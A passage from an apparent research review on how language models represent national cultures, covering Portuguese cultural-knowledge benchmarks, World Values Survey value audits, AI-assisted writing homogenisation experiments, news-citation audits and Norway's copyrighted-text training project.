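| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question only (%) | Tuguesice-PT, with instruction (%) | Portuguese BLEnD, question only (%) |
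|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 |

The larger Gervásio scored 14.1 points higher than Llama on the new dataset, a clear lead compared with 1.7 points on the *BLEnD* version. The gap between the two small models was only 1.5 points, or five questions.

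The lead disappeared once the models had the instruction, and Llama came out slightly ahead at both sizes. Further training seems to have made Gervásio default to Portugal more often, without adding information about the country. Branco and colleagues treat the instruction as an aid that inflates scores. This is fair if the goal is to measure what a model does by default, but a model that gets 78 per cent right after one extra sentence clearly contains a good deal of information about Portugal.

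The scores without the instruction are also low partly by design, because the guidelines favoured questions that ChatGPT gets wrong. And "Who was the first king?" has no correct answer without a specified country, so a helpful response might be to ask which one is meant.

### Knowing a country and assuming it

Other researchers have also found that models don't always use the cultural knowledge they have. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares English questions that name a culture with questions in the local language that do not. Models did better when the question named the culture, by 35 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 22 per cent in the 27B version. Naming the culture also made their answers more stereotyped.

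*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) studies units of measurement, which are more objective than customs. In its test conversations, a user hints at their country, for instance by mentioning a purchase from the French retailer Fnac, and then asks about the temperature or distance in a picture. The researchers tested one light closed model and several open-weight ones. When asked to name the user's country, the best model in each family was right about 80 per cent of the time after one clue and almost always after two. Yet the same models often answered the user in the wrong units.

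Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering nearly closed the gap for the larger ones, but the smaller ones still fell short. The models' default was only partly American. With no clues about the user, several guessed the United States more often than anywhere else, but they mostly answered in metric units.

Scale seems to help here too, but not enough. On Tuguesice-PT, Llama 8B scored about a quarter as much without the instruction as with it, Llama 70B two-fifths as much, and Gemini 2.5 Flash just under half. For many factual questions, telling the chatbot where you live would be far cheaper than building a national model.

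### Countries with a larger neighbour in the same language

A model's assumptions matter most where several countries share a language, which is also where measurements are scarcest. In *BLEnD*, GPT-4's scores for South and North Korea differed by 31.6 points. North Korea is an extreme case because of its isolation, and Myung and colleagues had trouble finding enough people from there to write the answers. The scores for Spain and Mexico, which share a language but are not isolated in this way, differed by only 4.4 points.

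None of these tests allows a clean comparison between Portugal and Brazil. Tuguesice-PT covers only Portugal, and its published scores do not show whether models that got a question wrong gave the Brazilian answer instead. *INCLUDE-2.0* has 869 questions from Portugal and 425 from Brazil, but Romanou and colleagues report only how much it helps to ask in Portuguese instead of English. The benefit was 0.5 points for Portugal and 1.4 for Brazil. These figures are too close to tell apart, and they do not show which country the models know better.

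The same measure gives a more suggestive result for Hong Kong. Asking in Chinese raised accuracy by 3.6 points on questions from mainland China but lowered it by 1.2 points on questions from Hong Kong. This may be because most Chinese-language text is about the mainland, or because people write a lot about Hong Kong in English. Small countries don't always do worse, though. Among Spanish-speaking countries, Uruguay was below average on this measure, but Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia were above it.

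None of these benchmarks measures how well models know Canada compared with the United States, or Austria compared with Germany. All 846 Canadian questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* are in French, and all 1,912 German-language questions come from Germany. *BLEnD* includes neither Canada nor Austria, and *CulturalBench* reports its results by world region, which would hide a difference between neighbours. Researchers could fairly easily build a test by borrowing the Portuguese rule that the answer must differ between countries. For example, they could ask in German when the national holiday is, with a few hints that the user is in Vienna, and count how often a model gives Germany's date, 3 October, instead of Austria's, 26 October.

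## Whose values models express, and how far surveys can show it

Most researchers who study whose values a model expresses use the World Values Survey, which has collected answers to similar questions from large samples of people in many countries since 1981. They ask a model the same questions and look for the countries whose answers are closest to the model's.

### Placing a model on a map of national values

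The best-known version of this method uses the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which is based on ten survey questions. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities people want in children. A statistical technique called principal component analysis reduces the ten answers to two coordinates. The horizontal one runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The vertical one runs from traditional to secular values.

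To place a model on the map, researchers put its ten answers through the same calculation. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, set out the steps. They subtract the human average from each answer, divide by the human standard deviation, and apply the weights that produced the map. The distance between a model *m* and a country *c* is then the length of a straight line between them:

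d(*m*, *c*) = √[(x*ₘ* − x*꜀*)² + (y*ₘ* − y*꜀*)²]

Suppose a model is at (2.5, 0.5), country A is at (1.3, 1.0) and country B is at (−0.7, −1.9). The model's distance to A is √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3 and its distance to B is √(3.2² + 2.4²) = 4.0, so its answers look much more like A's. The researchers might then try cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person from a named country. If prompting it to answer as someone from B moved it to (0.5, −1.0), its distance to B would fall to √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5.

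### The GPT models of 2020 to 2024

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues applied this method to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and compared them with 107 countries and territories. They asked every question in English and, for all models but GPT-3, averaged the results over ten wordings of the instruction. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's distance from Finland was 0.20, and its distance from Jordan was 4.10. The models leaned very consistently towards self-expression, but their positions on the traditional–secular axis varied, with no trend over time.

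Cultural prompting reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of each country from 2.42 to 1.57. It brought GPT-4o closer to 71 per cent of countries, GPT-4 to 78 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo to 81 per cent. GPT-4o's distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and to Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. Its default answers were therefore closer to Finnish ones than the answers it gave when asked to respond as a typical Finn.

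These results are dated, since the newest of the five models came out in May 2024. Other research from the period found a different fault. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that when models described the values of many countries, the results all bunched near the middle of the scale.

### An audit of advice

People rarely ask a chatbot to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, and are more likely to ask for advice about their parents. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas. In one, the user's family is pressing the user to marry a suitable person the user has no feelings for. In another, a husband expects his wife to give up her career.

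The dilemmas came from imaginary users in ten countries. The prompts were in English or the local language, and some added a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a benchmark for the country, taken from the World Values Survey, so a positive number means the advice was more individualist than the benchmark.

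The average gap was +0.76. It was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and negative only for Japan (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models give Western-style advice almost everywhere, and that they treat Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype of a group-minded society. The Western lean was strongest on marriage and women's careers, but when users wanted to challenge a manager's decision, the models advised slightly more deference than the benchmark predicted.

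The benchmarks are a weak point, however. The paper describes 1 and 5 as the ends of each survey question's response scale. Japan scores exactly 5.00 on divorce, which would mean every Japanese respondent gave the most permissive answer. It is far more likely that the scale runs from the lowest national average to the highest. Japan's benchmark is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, and no reply can score above 5, so Japan's gap on those dilemmas could never be positive. Nigeria has the opposite problem, with benchmarks of 1.00 or 1.09 for four dilemmas.

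Some benchmarks also seem to come from the wrong questions. In the survey's seventh wave, the question the audit uses for divorce appears to be about respect for authority, and the one it uses for authority appears to be about confidence in the government. Because the Nigerian prompts were all in English, a third of them contained no hint that the user was Nigerian. The sizes of the national gaps, including Japan's reversal, are therefore doubtful.

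The raw ratings don't depend on the benchmarks and are informative on their own. The table shows the average for the three models. For comparison, English prompts that named no country scored 4.23.

| User's country | Local language, country not named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
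| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Nigeria (English throughout) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

The judges treated a score of 3 as balanced, and almost all the advice was on the individualist side of it. The models adapted to some users. Advice to Indians was close to balanced, and naming the country lowered the score by about half a point for Mexico and China but made little difference for Russia. The main remaining doubt is about the judges, which agreed with each other only moderately (a correlation of 0.58) and may share the lean of the models they rated. No one from the ten countries checked the ratings.

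### Asking in the local language

In the advice audit, once the prompt named the country, its language made almost no difference on average to how collectivist the advice was. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, so the two effects offset each other in the average.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found more benefit from changing the prompt language. They asked eight models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer to 144 questions from the World Values Survey, and scored how closely the estimates matched real opinion. Switching the prompt from English to the language of the country's own questionnaire improved the match in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons.

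The gains were small. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837 when the researchers asked in Chinese. Telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person raised it by about as much, and doing both raised it to 0.859. By comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. Asking for percentages arguably tests a model's knowledge of Chinese opinion, which may have little effect on the advice it gives. Liu and colleagues note that a 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues found no benefit from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

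Using a different language can change a model's answers without making them more typical of that language's speakers. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 short passages in 16 languages on topics such as immigration and climate policy. For each model, language and topic, they collected passages that argued for a position, argued against it or were meant to be neutral. They then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides.

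The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. But no language generally produced more conservative answers than another, because the direction of the difference changed with the topic. The shifts also matched the cultural values of the languages' speakers no better than chance. All the models received the same translated phrases, so some of the effect may come from how those phrases were translated.

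Language may still prompt a recognisable cultural shift in some narrower areas. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that, when prompted in English rather than Chinese, models rated the same symptoms of depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. People had shown a similar difference in earlier research.

### How post-training moves a model's values

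Pretraining exposes a model to the often conflicting opinions of millions of writers, and post-training can favour some of these opinions over others. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with American opinion polls. Four had only been pretrained, and developers had tuned the other five further, using human feedback or example answers. The tuned models leaned to the left of the American public and reflected the views of people aged 65 and over poorly. Because the study compared finished models, it could not show when in post-training the change happened.

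In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tested them at regular intervals to track how their expressed values changed. They used 550 questions on contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example answers, often very early in that stage.

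The choice of training examples strongly affected the model's replies on immigration. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral replies by 38 percentage points. That share neared its peak within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely raised the share of neutral replies but raised the share supporting immigration by 15 points.

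Preference optimisation, the later stage in which a model learns from comparisons between answers, usually changed the model's stance less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express nearly the same values, so the model can learn little about values from comparing them. One method still raised support on climate change by 27 points. When the team built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference optimisation could change the model's stance substantially.

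Values can therefore pass from one developer to another through example answers. WildChat contains GPT-3.5's replies, and the models trained on it became more neutral, much as GPT-3.5 was known to be. If developers in other countries use similar data, this might help explain why a model's nationality is a poor guide to its values. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on how well they reproduced survey answers from the three countries. None did best on its own country, and the Chinese model's worst results were for China. (It was also much the smallest of the three, which makes the comparison less clean.)

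Post-training also narrows the range of opinion that a model can imitate. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real survey respondents from 12 countries, had them answer as those people, and compared the spread of their answers with the real spread. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 70B's answers were 1.22 times as spread out as the human ones. Supervised fine-tuning cut this by about half, to 0.59, but made predictions of individual answers only 0.9 percentage points more accurate. Further training on the survey itself improved accuracy but reduced the spread again.

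The direction of the change is harder to predict. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey-based study of 106 models, found that instruction tuning moved Qwen models almost directly towards the average human respondent but moved early Llama models in quite a different direction. Post-training does not inevitably make a model Western, and developers could presumably steer it elsewhere by choosing different examples.

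### Unstable answers

Critics of survey audits object that a model may not have a stable position to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

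Khan and colleagues also questioned whether models can imitate a nation at all. With one cultural prompt, the average distance between the models' answers and human ones was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. A prompt optimised by software reduced the ratio to 1.94. A Nigerian's answers would tend to be a better guide to German opinion than those of a model told to be German. These results may look much worse than GPT-4o's for Jordan because Khan and colleagues compared answers question by question, whereas the map reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so errors on individual questions can cancel out.

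Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when forced to choose, valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues later reproduced this pattern with a scale that had no neutral option, but when they added "no preference", GPT-4o picked it every time. A researcher would therefore report a serious bias or none, depending on whether the scale included that option.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the instability of the cultural map itself, using 12 models. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between 30 wordings of the instruction, and divided the sum by the spread between models:

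noise-to-signal ratio = (σ between runs + σ between wordings) ÷ σ between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs, or 42 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. Switching to a friendly or combative tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and an average country in the earlier study. Qwen2.5 3B hardly moved. Some models also refused to answer questions that strongly affect the result. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the question on national pride, so neither could go on the map.

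In the 42 per cent figure, the "signal" is the difference between one model and another. If all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answer to a question, there would be almost no signal, and a little noise would push the ratio above 1. A high ratio therefore means that the question cannot separate the models, not that the models are as close to Jordan as to Finland.

Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their designs in advance and have others try to overturn the results.

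### What a questionnaire leaves out

Even if a model's survey answers were perfectly stable, they might not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. Some of the map's questions, such as how happy respondents are or whether they have signed a petition, make little sense for a model. Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to such surveys correlate with their behaviour, but that we can't assume the same of models.

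The advice audit gives some reason to doubt that survey scores predict the advice models give. A single score for individualism would not have predicted that the same models would tell people to follow their hearts in marriage and keep quiet at work. Similarly, when Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between job applicants' cover letters written in individualist, collectivist and other styles, the models' preferences changed if they had to give reasons first. None of these studies put both the survey questions and the dilemmas to the same models, which would be a fairly easy way to find out how well one predicts the other.

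National averages can also hide disagreement within a country. Suppose that half the people in a country say abortion is never justifiable (1 on a scale of 10) and half say it always is (10). The average is 5.5, so a model that answered 5 or 6 would appear to match the country almost perfectly, even though nobody there gave that answer. Real populations are less extreme, but Ziaei's data suggest that the problem is substantial, since about 37 per cent of individual responses differed from the country's most common answer to the question.

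Zhang and colleagues sorted the survey's respondents into five broad types, such as those who stress novelty and independence or those who stress power and convention, and found that countries differ mainly in their mix of these types. If so, a model that is "far from Nigeria" may still be close to many Nigerians. A Nigerian feminist and her grandfather might disagree about its advice on arranged marriage as sharply as a typical Nigerian and a typical Swede would.

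### What the surveys can establish

The broad lean towards self-expression is well supported. In testing the map's reliability, Nguyen and Ahmad were able to place ten models on it, and all ten were in the self-expression half, including three Chinese Qwen models and one from another Chinese developer. Eren and colleagues got a similar result when they told five open-weight models to answer as members of 234 occupations. Accountants and auditors came out more secular, and religious occupations more traditional, but most fields stayed in the Western-leaning part of the map. The advice audit, which doesn't use the map, also supports this finding. Because these methods have different weaknesses, a single artefact is unlikely to explain all the results.

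The distances are also large enough that a good deal of noise would not erase them. The biggest shift Nguyen and Ahmad found from a change of tone was 2.4 units, while GPT-4o was 4.1 units from Jordan.

Even "Western" may be too specific a description of the values models express. A search for the nearest country will always return one, even if the model resembles no country closely. Zhang and colleagues found that most models were further from their closest national match than the two most different countries were from each other. The models clustered near a type of respondent who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and who makes up only about a tenth of those surveyed. This suggests that models express an idealised set of values that happens to be closer to the values common in Helsinki than to those common in Amman.

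The cause of this lean is less certain. Tao and colleagues suggested the English prompts, the training text and the values of American developers as possible explanations. Nguyen and Ahmad's replication cannot separate these explanations because it also used only English prompts, even for the Chinese and Arabic models. The fine-tuning experiments show that example answers can shift a model's values quickly, but they did not measure how much pretraining had already contributed.

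Survey audits cannot yet make precise national comparisons, which matters most for small countries. GPT-4o's default position was 0.20 from Finland and 0.45 from Switzerland, so the two countries can be at most 0.65 apart on the map. Changing the tone of the instruction can move a model several times that distance. An audit can therefore show that a model's answers are unlike those of most Jordanians, but not whether they are closer to Swiss or Finnish answers.

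## What happens to the people who write and search with these models

A model's leanings matter to a country mainly if they change what people there write, read or watch. Researchers have tested this for writing by comparing people who used a model with similar people who did not. For films, music and news, most of the evidence is about what models recommend or cite, rather than how that affects people's choices.

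### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, measured how AI suggestions affect people's writing. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country, and randomly assigned them to write with or without AI. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. In the AI groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in grey whenever the writer paused, which the writer could accept by pressing Tab.

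| | Indians, no AI | Indians, AI | Americans, no AI | Americans, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 36 | 29 | 29 |
| Average time per text (seconds) | 278 | 180 | 232 | 161 |
| Share of text from AI | none | 53% | none | 42% |

Indians saved 35 per cent of their time and Americans about 30 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper nevertheless concludes that Americans gained more, because each suggestion they accepted sped them up more. Indians accepted more suggestions and had to change them more often. That is a fair criticism of the suggestions' quality, but someone writing an email will care more about the total time.

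To measure whether the texts became more alike, the team used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They compared lists *a* and *b* by cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists that have nothing in common. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a moderate increase of 0.44 standard deviations. The paper's significance test overstates the certainty of this increase, because it treats almost 7,000 pairs of texts as independent although they came from 118 people.

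Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which group's writing moved towards the other's. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared Indians who had AI with Americans who did not, and Americans who had AI with Indians who did not. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations in the first comparison and 0.12 in the second, so Indians seem to have moved further. Indians' vocabulary also became as varied as Americans', which did not change.

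Westernisation is only one possible explanation. Indians took more of their text from the model, so they would have moved further towards almost any style it suggested, including a bland one halfway between the two groups. Americans also wrote more like one another. AI made the two groups' emails harder to tell apart as well. A simple classifier could distinguish Indian from American emails 83 per cent of the time when they were written without AI, and 60 per cent when they were written with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55 per cent. But the most common suggestions for the emails were phrases like "finds you well", which the researchers themselves call generic.

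The Western lean is clearer in the other tasks. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for the festival. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who wrote with AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. There is less evidence that people changed their choices. Three of the 36 Indians who wrote with AI chose sushi and none of the 24 who wrote without it did, but Christmas was about equally popular in both groups.

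### Later experiments

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted this set-up for 149 Indians and Americans. The Indians again relied more on the model, which supplied 44 per cent of their text, compared with 18 per cent of the Americans'. This is only a partial replication. Every group had AI suggestions, so the experiment could not test whether they make writing more Western.

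The study mainly tested a warning. Some participants first saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to questions from the World Values Survey. They took 24 per cent of their text from the model, compared with 36 per cent among those who saw no chart, and their essays were less alike. But when people answered the questions themselves before seeing the chart, their essays were slightly more alike than those of the no-chart group. A warning may help, but the effect looks fragile.

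*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote three awkward emails to a boss. They wrote the first alone, then received complete AI drafts in their own language for the other two, one direct and one indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. Japanese participants, who were more indirect to begin with, used 3.70 fewer markers with the direct draft, while the indirect draft changed their rate by only 0.23. Americans used 4.90 more with the indirect draft, and the direct draft changed their rate by 0.53.

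So a model that writes in a Japanese style would change American emails too, and the influence is not limited to American models or to users in poorer countries. The size of the shift is less surprising given that, on average, more than 85 per cent of the words in the finished emails came from the draft. An unfamiliar draft was almost certain to make the email unfamiliar too. Sakai and colleagues also chose the drafts to maximise the contrast. In their preparatory tests, models wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English, so the mismatch in an ordinary Japanese office is probably smaller.

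Not every experiment finds that AI makes writing more alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay. Half could use AI, and about 70 per cent of those did. Detection software flagged more of their text as AI-generated, but their essays were no more alike than the control group's. When the students wrote again without AI a week later, the traces of AI text were gone.

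This study measured effects on people but did not compare cultures, and an essay on carbon capture may show little national style. Students also chose when to consult the chatbot, and most often asked it to explain something, whereas the autocomplete in the Indian experiment interrupted writers at every pause. The follow-up suggests that an effect on finished text need not become a habit. But it took place one week after a single session, so it is weak evidence about people who have used AI at work every day for years.

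### Wording and ideas

Texts can become more alike in phrasing while their ideas stay varied. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined code that people submitted to Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, from 2019 to mid-2026. The submissions became more alike in their wording but not in their approach to the problem. The study is observational, so it can't isolate the effect of AI. Unlike someone writing about Diwali, contestants also have a strong reason to look for an approach that nobody else has tried.

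When people write prose with a model, they seem to pick up ideas from it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that topics the AI suggested tended to appear in the finished essays, even after allowing for text the writers had accepted directly. Counting accepted words would miss this kind of influence. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that AI help also made the structure of essays more alike in some respects, but that a different prompt to the same model could make it more varied.

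### Which films, music and brands models favour

Audits of recommendations measure only output. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) asked for film recommendations for users about whom the model had little or no information. With no information at all, 91.3 per cent of the recommended films were Western. Adding one word about nationality lowered the share to 48.0 per cent for "a Chinese" user and 22.0 per cent for "a Japanese" one, but left it at 91.3 per cent for "a German". "Western" is too broad a category to be much use here, since a Dane could receive only Western films and no Danish ones.

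*Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025), another audit of output, reports how models rated the music cultures of different countries. Western countries, especially the United States, scored well, while Asian and African countries scored much lower on almost everything except "tradition". Asking in Chinese did not reliably raise China's scores. There seem to be no comparable figures for books.

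In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put more than 2,000 questions on ten topics, such as hotels and running shoes, to versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The American models, GPT and Gemini, markedly favoured American names, and the Chinese model, DeepSeek, did so less. Asked which airlines had the best reputation for punctuality, GPT-4o listed three American airlines and then two Japanese ones. This study, too, measured the models' answers rather than their effect on users. Some American companies are popular everywhere, so it is hard to say how much of the preference is unfair.

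In a small country, answers from a larger country with the same language may displace local ones more than American answers do. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested models on questions that have different answers in different countries but do not name one. On the paper's measure, the tendency to assume the United States was 0.23 to 0.30 for questions about language and the state but only 0.07 for leisure and culture. Leisure and culture was also where models most strongly favoured some countries over others that share their language, generally those with larger populations. If this holds for German, an Austrian who asks about sport is more likely to get the answer for Germany than the one for the United States.

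### Whose news the answers cite

*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) made the most useful comparison for small countries, because it tested search engines alongside models. The researchers put questions about 1,901 news events from nine countries to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four models with web search. They varied the language and the user's apparent location, then identified which country each news outlet came from. This was another study of output, with no participants reading the answers.

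For a local person asking in the local language, an average of 41.3 per cent of the news outlets that the search engines drew on were domestic. The models' shares were between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 points (Perplexity) lower. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where every system drew more than half of its news outlets from the country itself. Elsewhere, the domestic share was generally higher in countries with more websites registered under their own domain. All four models drew on a narrower range of outlets than the search engines for questions in English about a single country, but Grok drew on a wider range for questions in the local language.

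The models in this study were mostly small and are now old. The questions about Haiti were in French, so the study can't show what happens to someone who asks in Haitian Creole.

A newer audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), found that English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received 5.4 per cent of citations in answers to questions in Russian, while the most-cited Russian-language outlet received 2.2 per cent. The total share of Russian sources could still be large, since these figures cover only individual outlets. Sources also varied by chatbot. Claude 4.5 Sonnet often cited a Hindi news site for questions in Hindi, while Grok relied heavily on BBC News in every region except the Hindi one.

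News is also a small part of what these systems cite. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed over 366,000 citations and found that 9 per cent were to news, with a few outlets receiving most of those. Yang also went slightly beyond the systems' output by looking at which answers people preferred. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the news sources significantly affected users' satisfaction, so people may not notice or mind where their news comes from.

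### Compared with what?

Defenders of the models can reply that search engines and social media already pushed foreign material at people in small countries. The Latin American figures partly support this. Nearly three-fifths of the news outlets that search engines offered local users were foreign before any chatbot was involved, and the models added at most 12 percentage points.

Writing had also begun to converge earlier. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained a classifier to predict authors' native language, or variety of English, from the abstracts of English-language research papers. Its accuracy was 72.8 per cent for papers published up to 2015, 65.0 per cent for 2016 to 2022, and 63.3 per cent for 2023 to 2025. The first, larger fall coincided with the arrival of much better machine translation, and the second was small enough to be chance. The evidence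 is observational and comes from one field, with only 50 papers per group in each period.

However, in the same study, the classifier's success rate fell from 73 to 48 per cent when GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts. The share of British abstracts it recognised fell from 56 to 11 per cent. Few researchers have a model rewrite everything, so these figures measure the model's output and are roughly an upper limit on its effect in practice. Still, they suggest that heavy use of language models could make abstracts harder to classify than the older tools did.

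Long-run comparisons are also easy to get wrong. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined a finding that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared. They replaced each comment with a random one of the same length and still got 81 per cent of the effect, so the measure had mostly picked up changes in length. They did not consider controlled experiments with embeddings, like those in the Indian study, to be at risk.

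Models also help people whom older tools served badly. A search engine can only return pages that someone has written, whereas a model can explain in Gujarati something that has been written about only in English. The leading models' exam scores in Gujarati suggest that they can often do this well. Homogenisation experiments mostly don't measure this benefit, because they recruit people who can already do the task. In the Indian experiment, all the participants wrote in English, and 85 per cent of the Indians had a degree. Someone who writes with a model's help, and would otherwise have written in English or not at all, may add to the national culture even if the result sounds a little foreign.

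Search engines let readers choose among sources, while chatbots merge sources into one answer. Kerche and colleagues note that chatbot users are less likely to click through to the sources. Autocomplete goes further by supplying sentences for people as they write.

To test the reply, researchers would need to follow people in several small countries for months. They could give one group a chatbot and another a search engine with ordinary spelling and translation tools. They would then record what people read rather than what the service offered, and ask everyone to write something unaided at the end. They should include people whose language has few good tools, and measure both how much participants write and how similar their writing is. Existing studies have parts of this design. Kerche and colleagues studied search engines but not readers. Agarwal and colleagues studied writers but gave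 the control group no tools. Contractor and Reyes had a realistic control group and a follow-up, but only at a single American college. If the chatbot group read less domestic news than the search group, the reply would be wrong about news. It could still be right about writing, if people with the chatbot wrote more in their own language and their work remained as varied.

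## What adding national text to a model changes

If a model knows too little about a country, the obvious remedy is to train it on more of that country's text. Norway came closest to a controlled test of this in 2024, after rights-holders there asked for payment and the government wanted to know what their text was worth.

### Why Norway ran the experiment

Norwegian law requires publishers to give the National Library copies of what they publish. NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* describes this collection as a strong foundation for training language models, but says developers mostly cannot use recent books and newspapers without infringing someone's rights.

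According to the National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024), the rights-holders' organisation demanded compensation from the government in November 2023 for the use of its members' work in training generative AI. The Ministry of Culture sent the library its assignment on 8 December, according to *The project "MIMIR" on copyrighted content*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The library, the University of Oslo and NTNU then had six months to assemble the data, train the models, write the tests and report.

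Because the government wanted evidence for a compensation scheme, the researchers compared text that rights-holders control with text that is free to use, rather than Norwegian text with foreign text. Even their smaller corpus contained a great deal of Norwegian, so the results show how adding more Norwegian text affects a model whose training data already includes plenty of it.

### Seventeen models

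The "base" corpus had 40.1 billion words, mostly from the open internet and public sources. The "extended" corpus added copyrighted books and newspapers, for a total of 82.1 billion words. The team trained one model from scratch on each corpus. They also continued pretraining the open-weight model Mistral 7B on each. All four core models processed the same amount of text, about 160 billion words.

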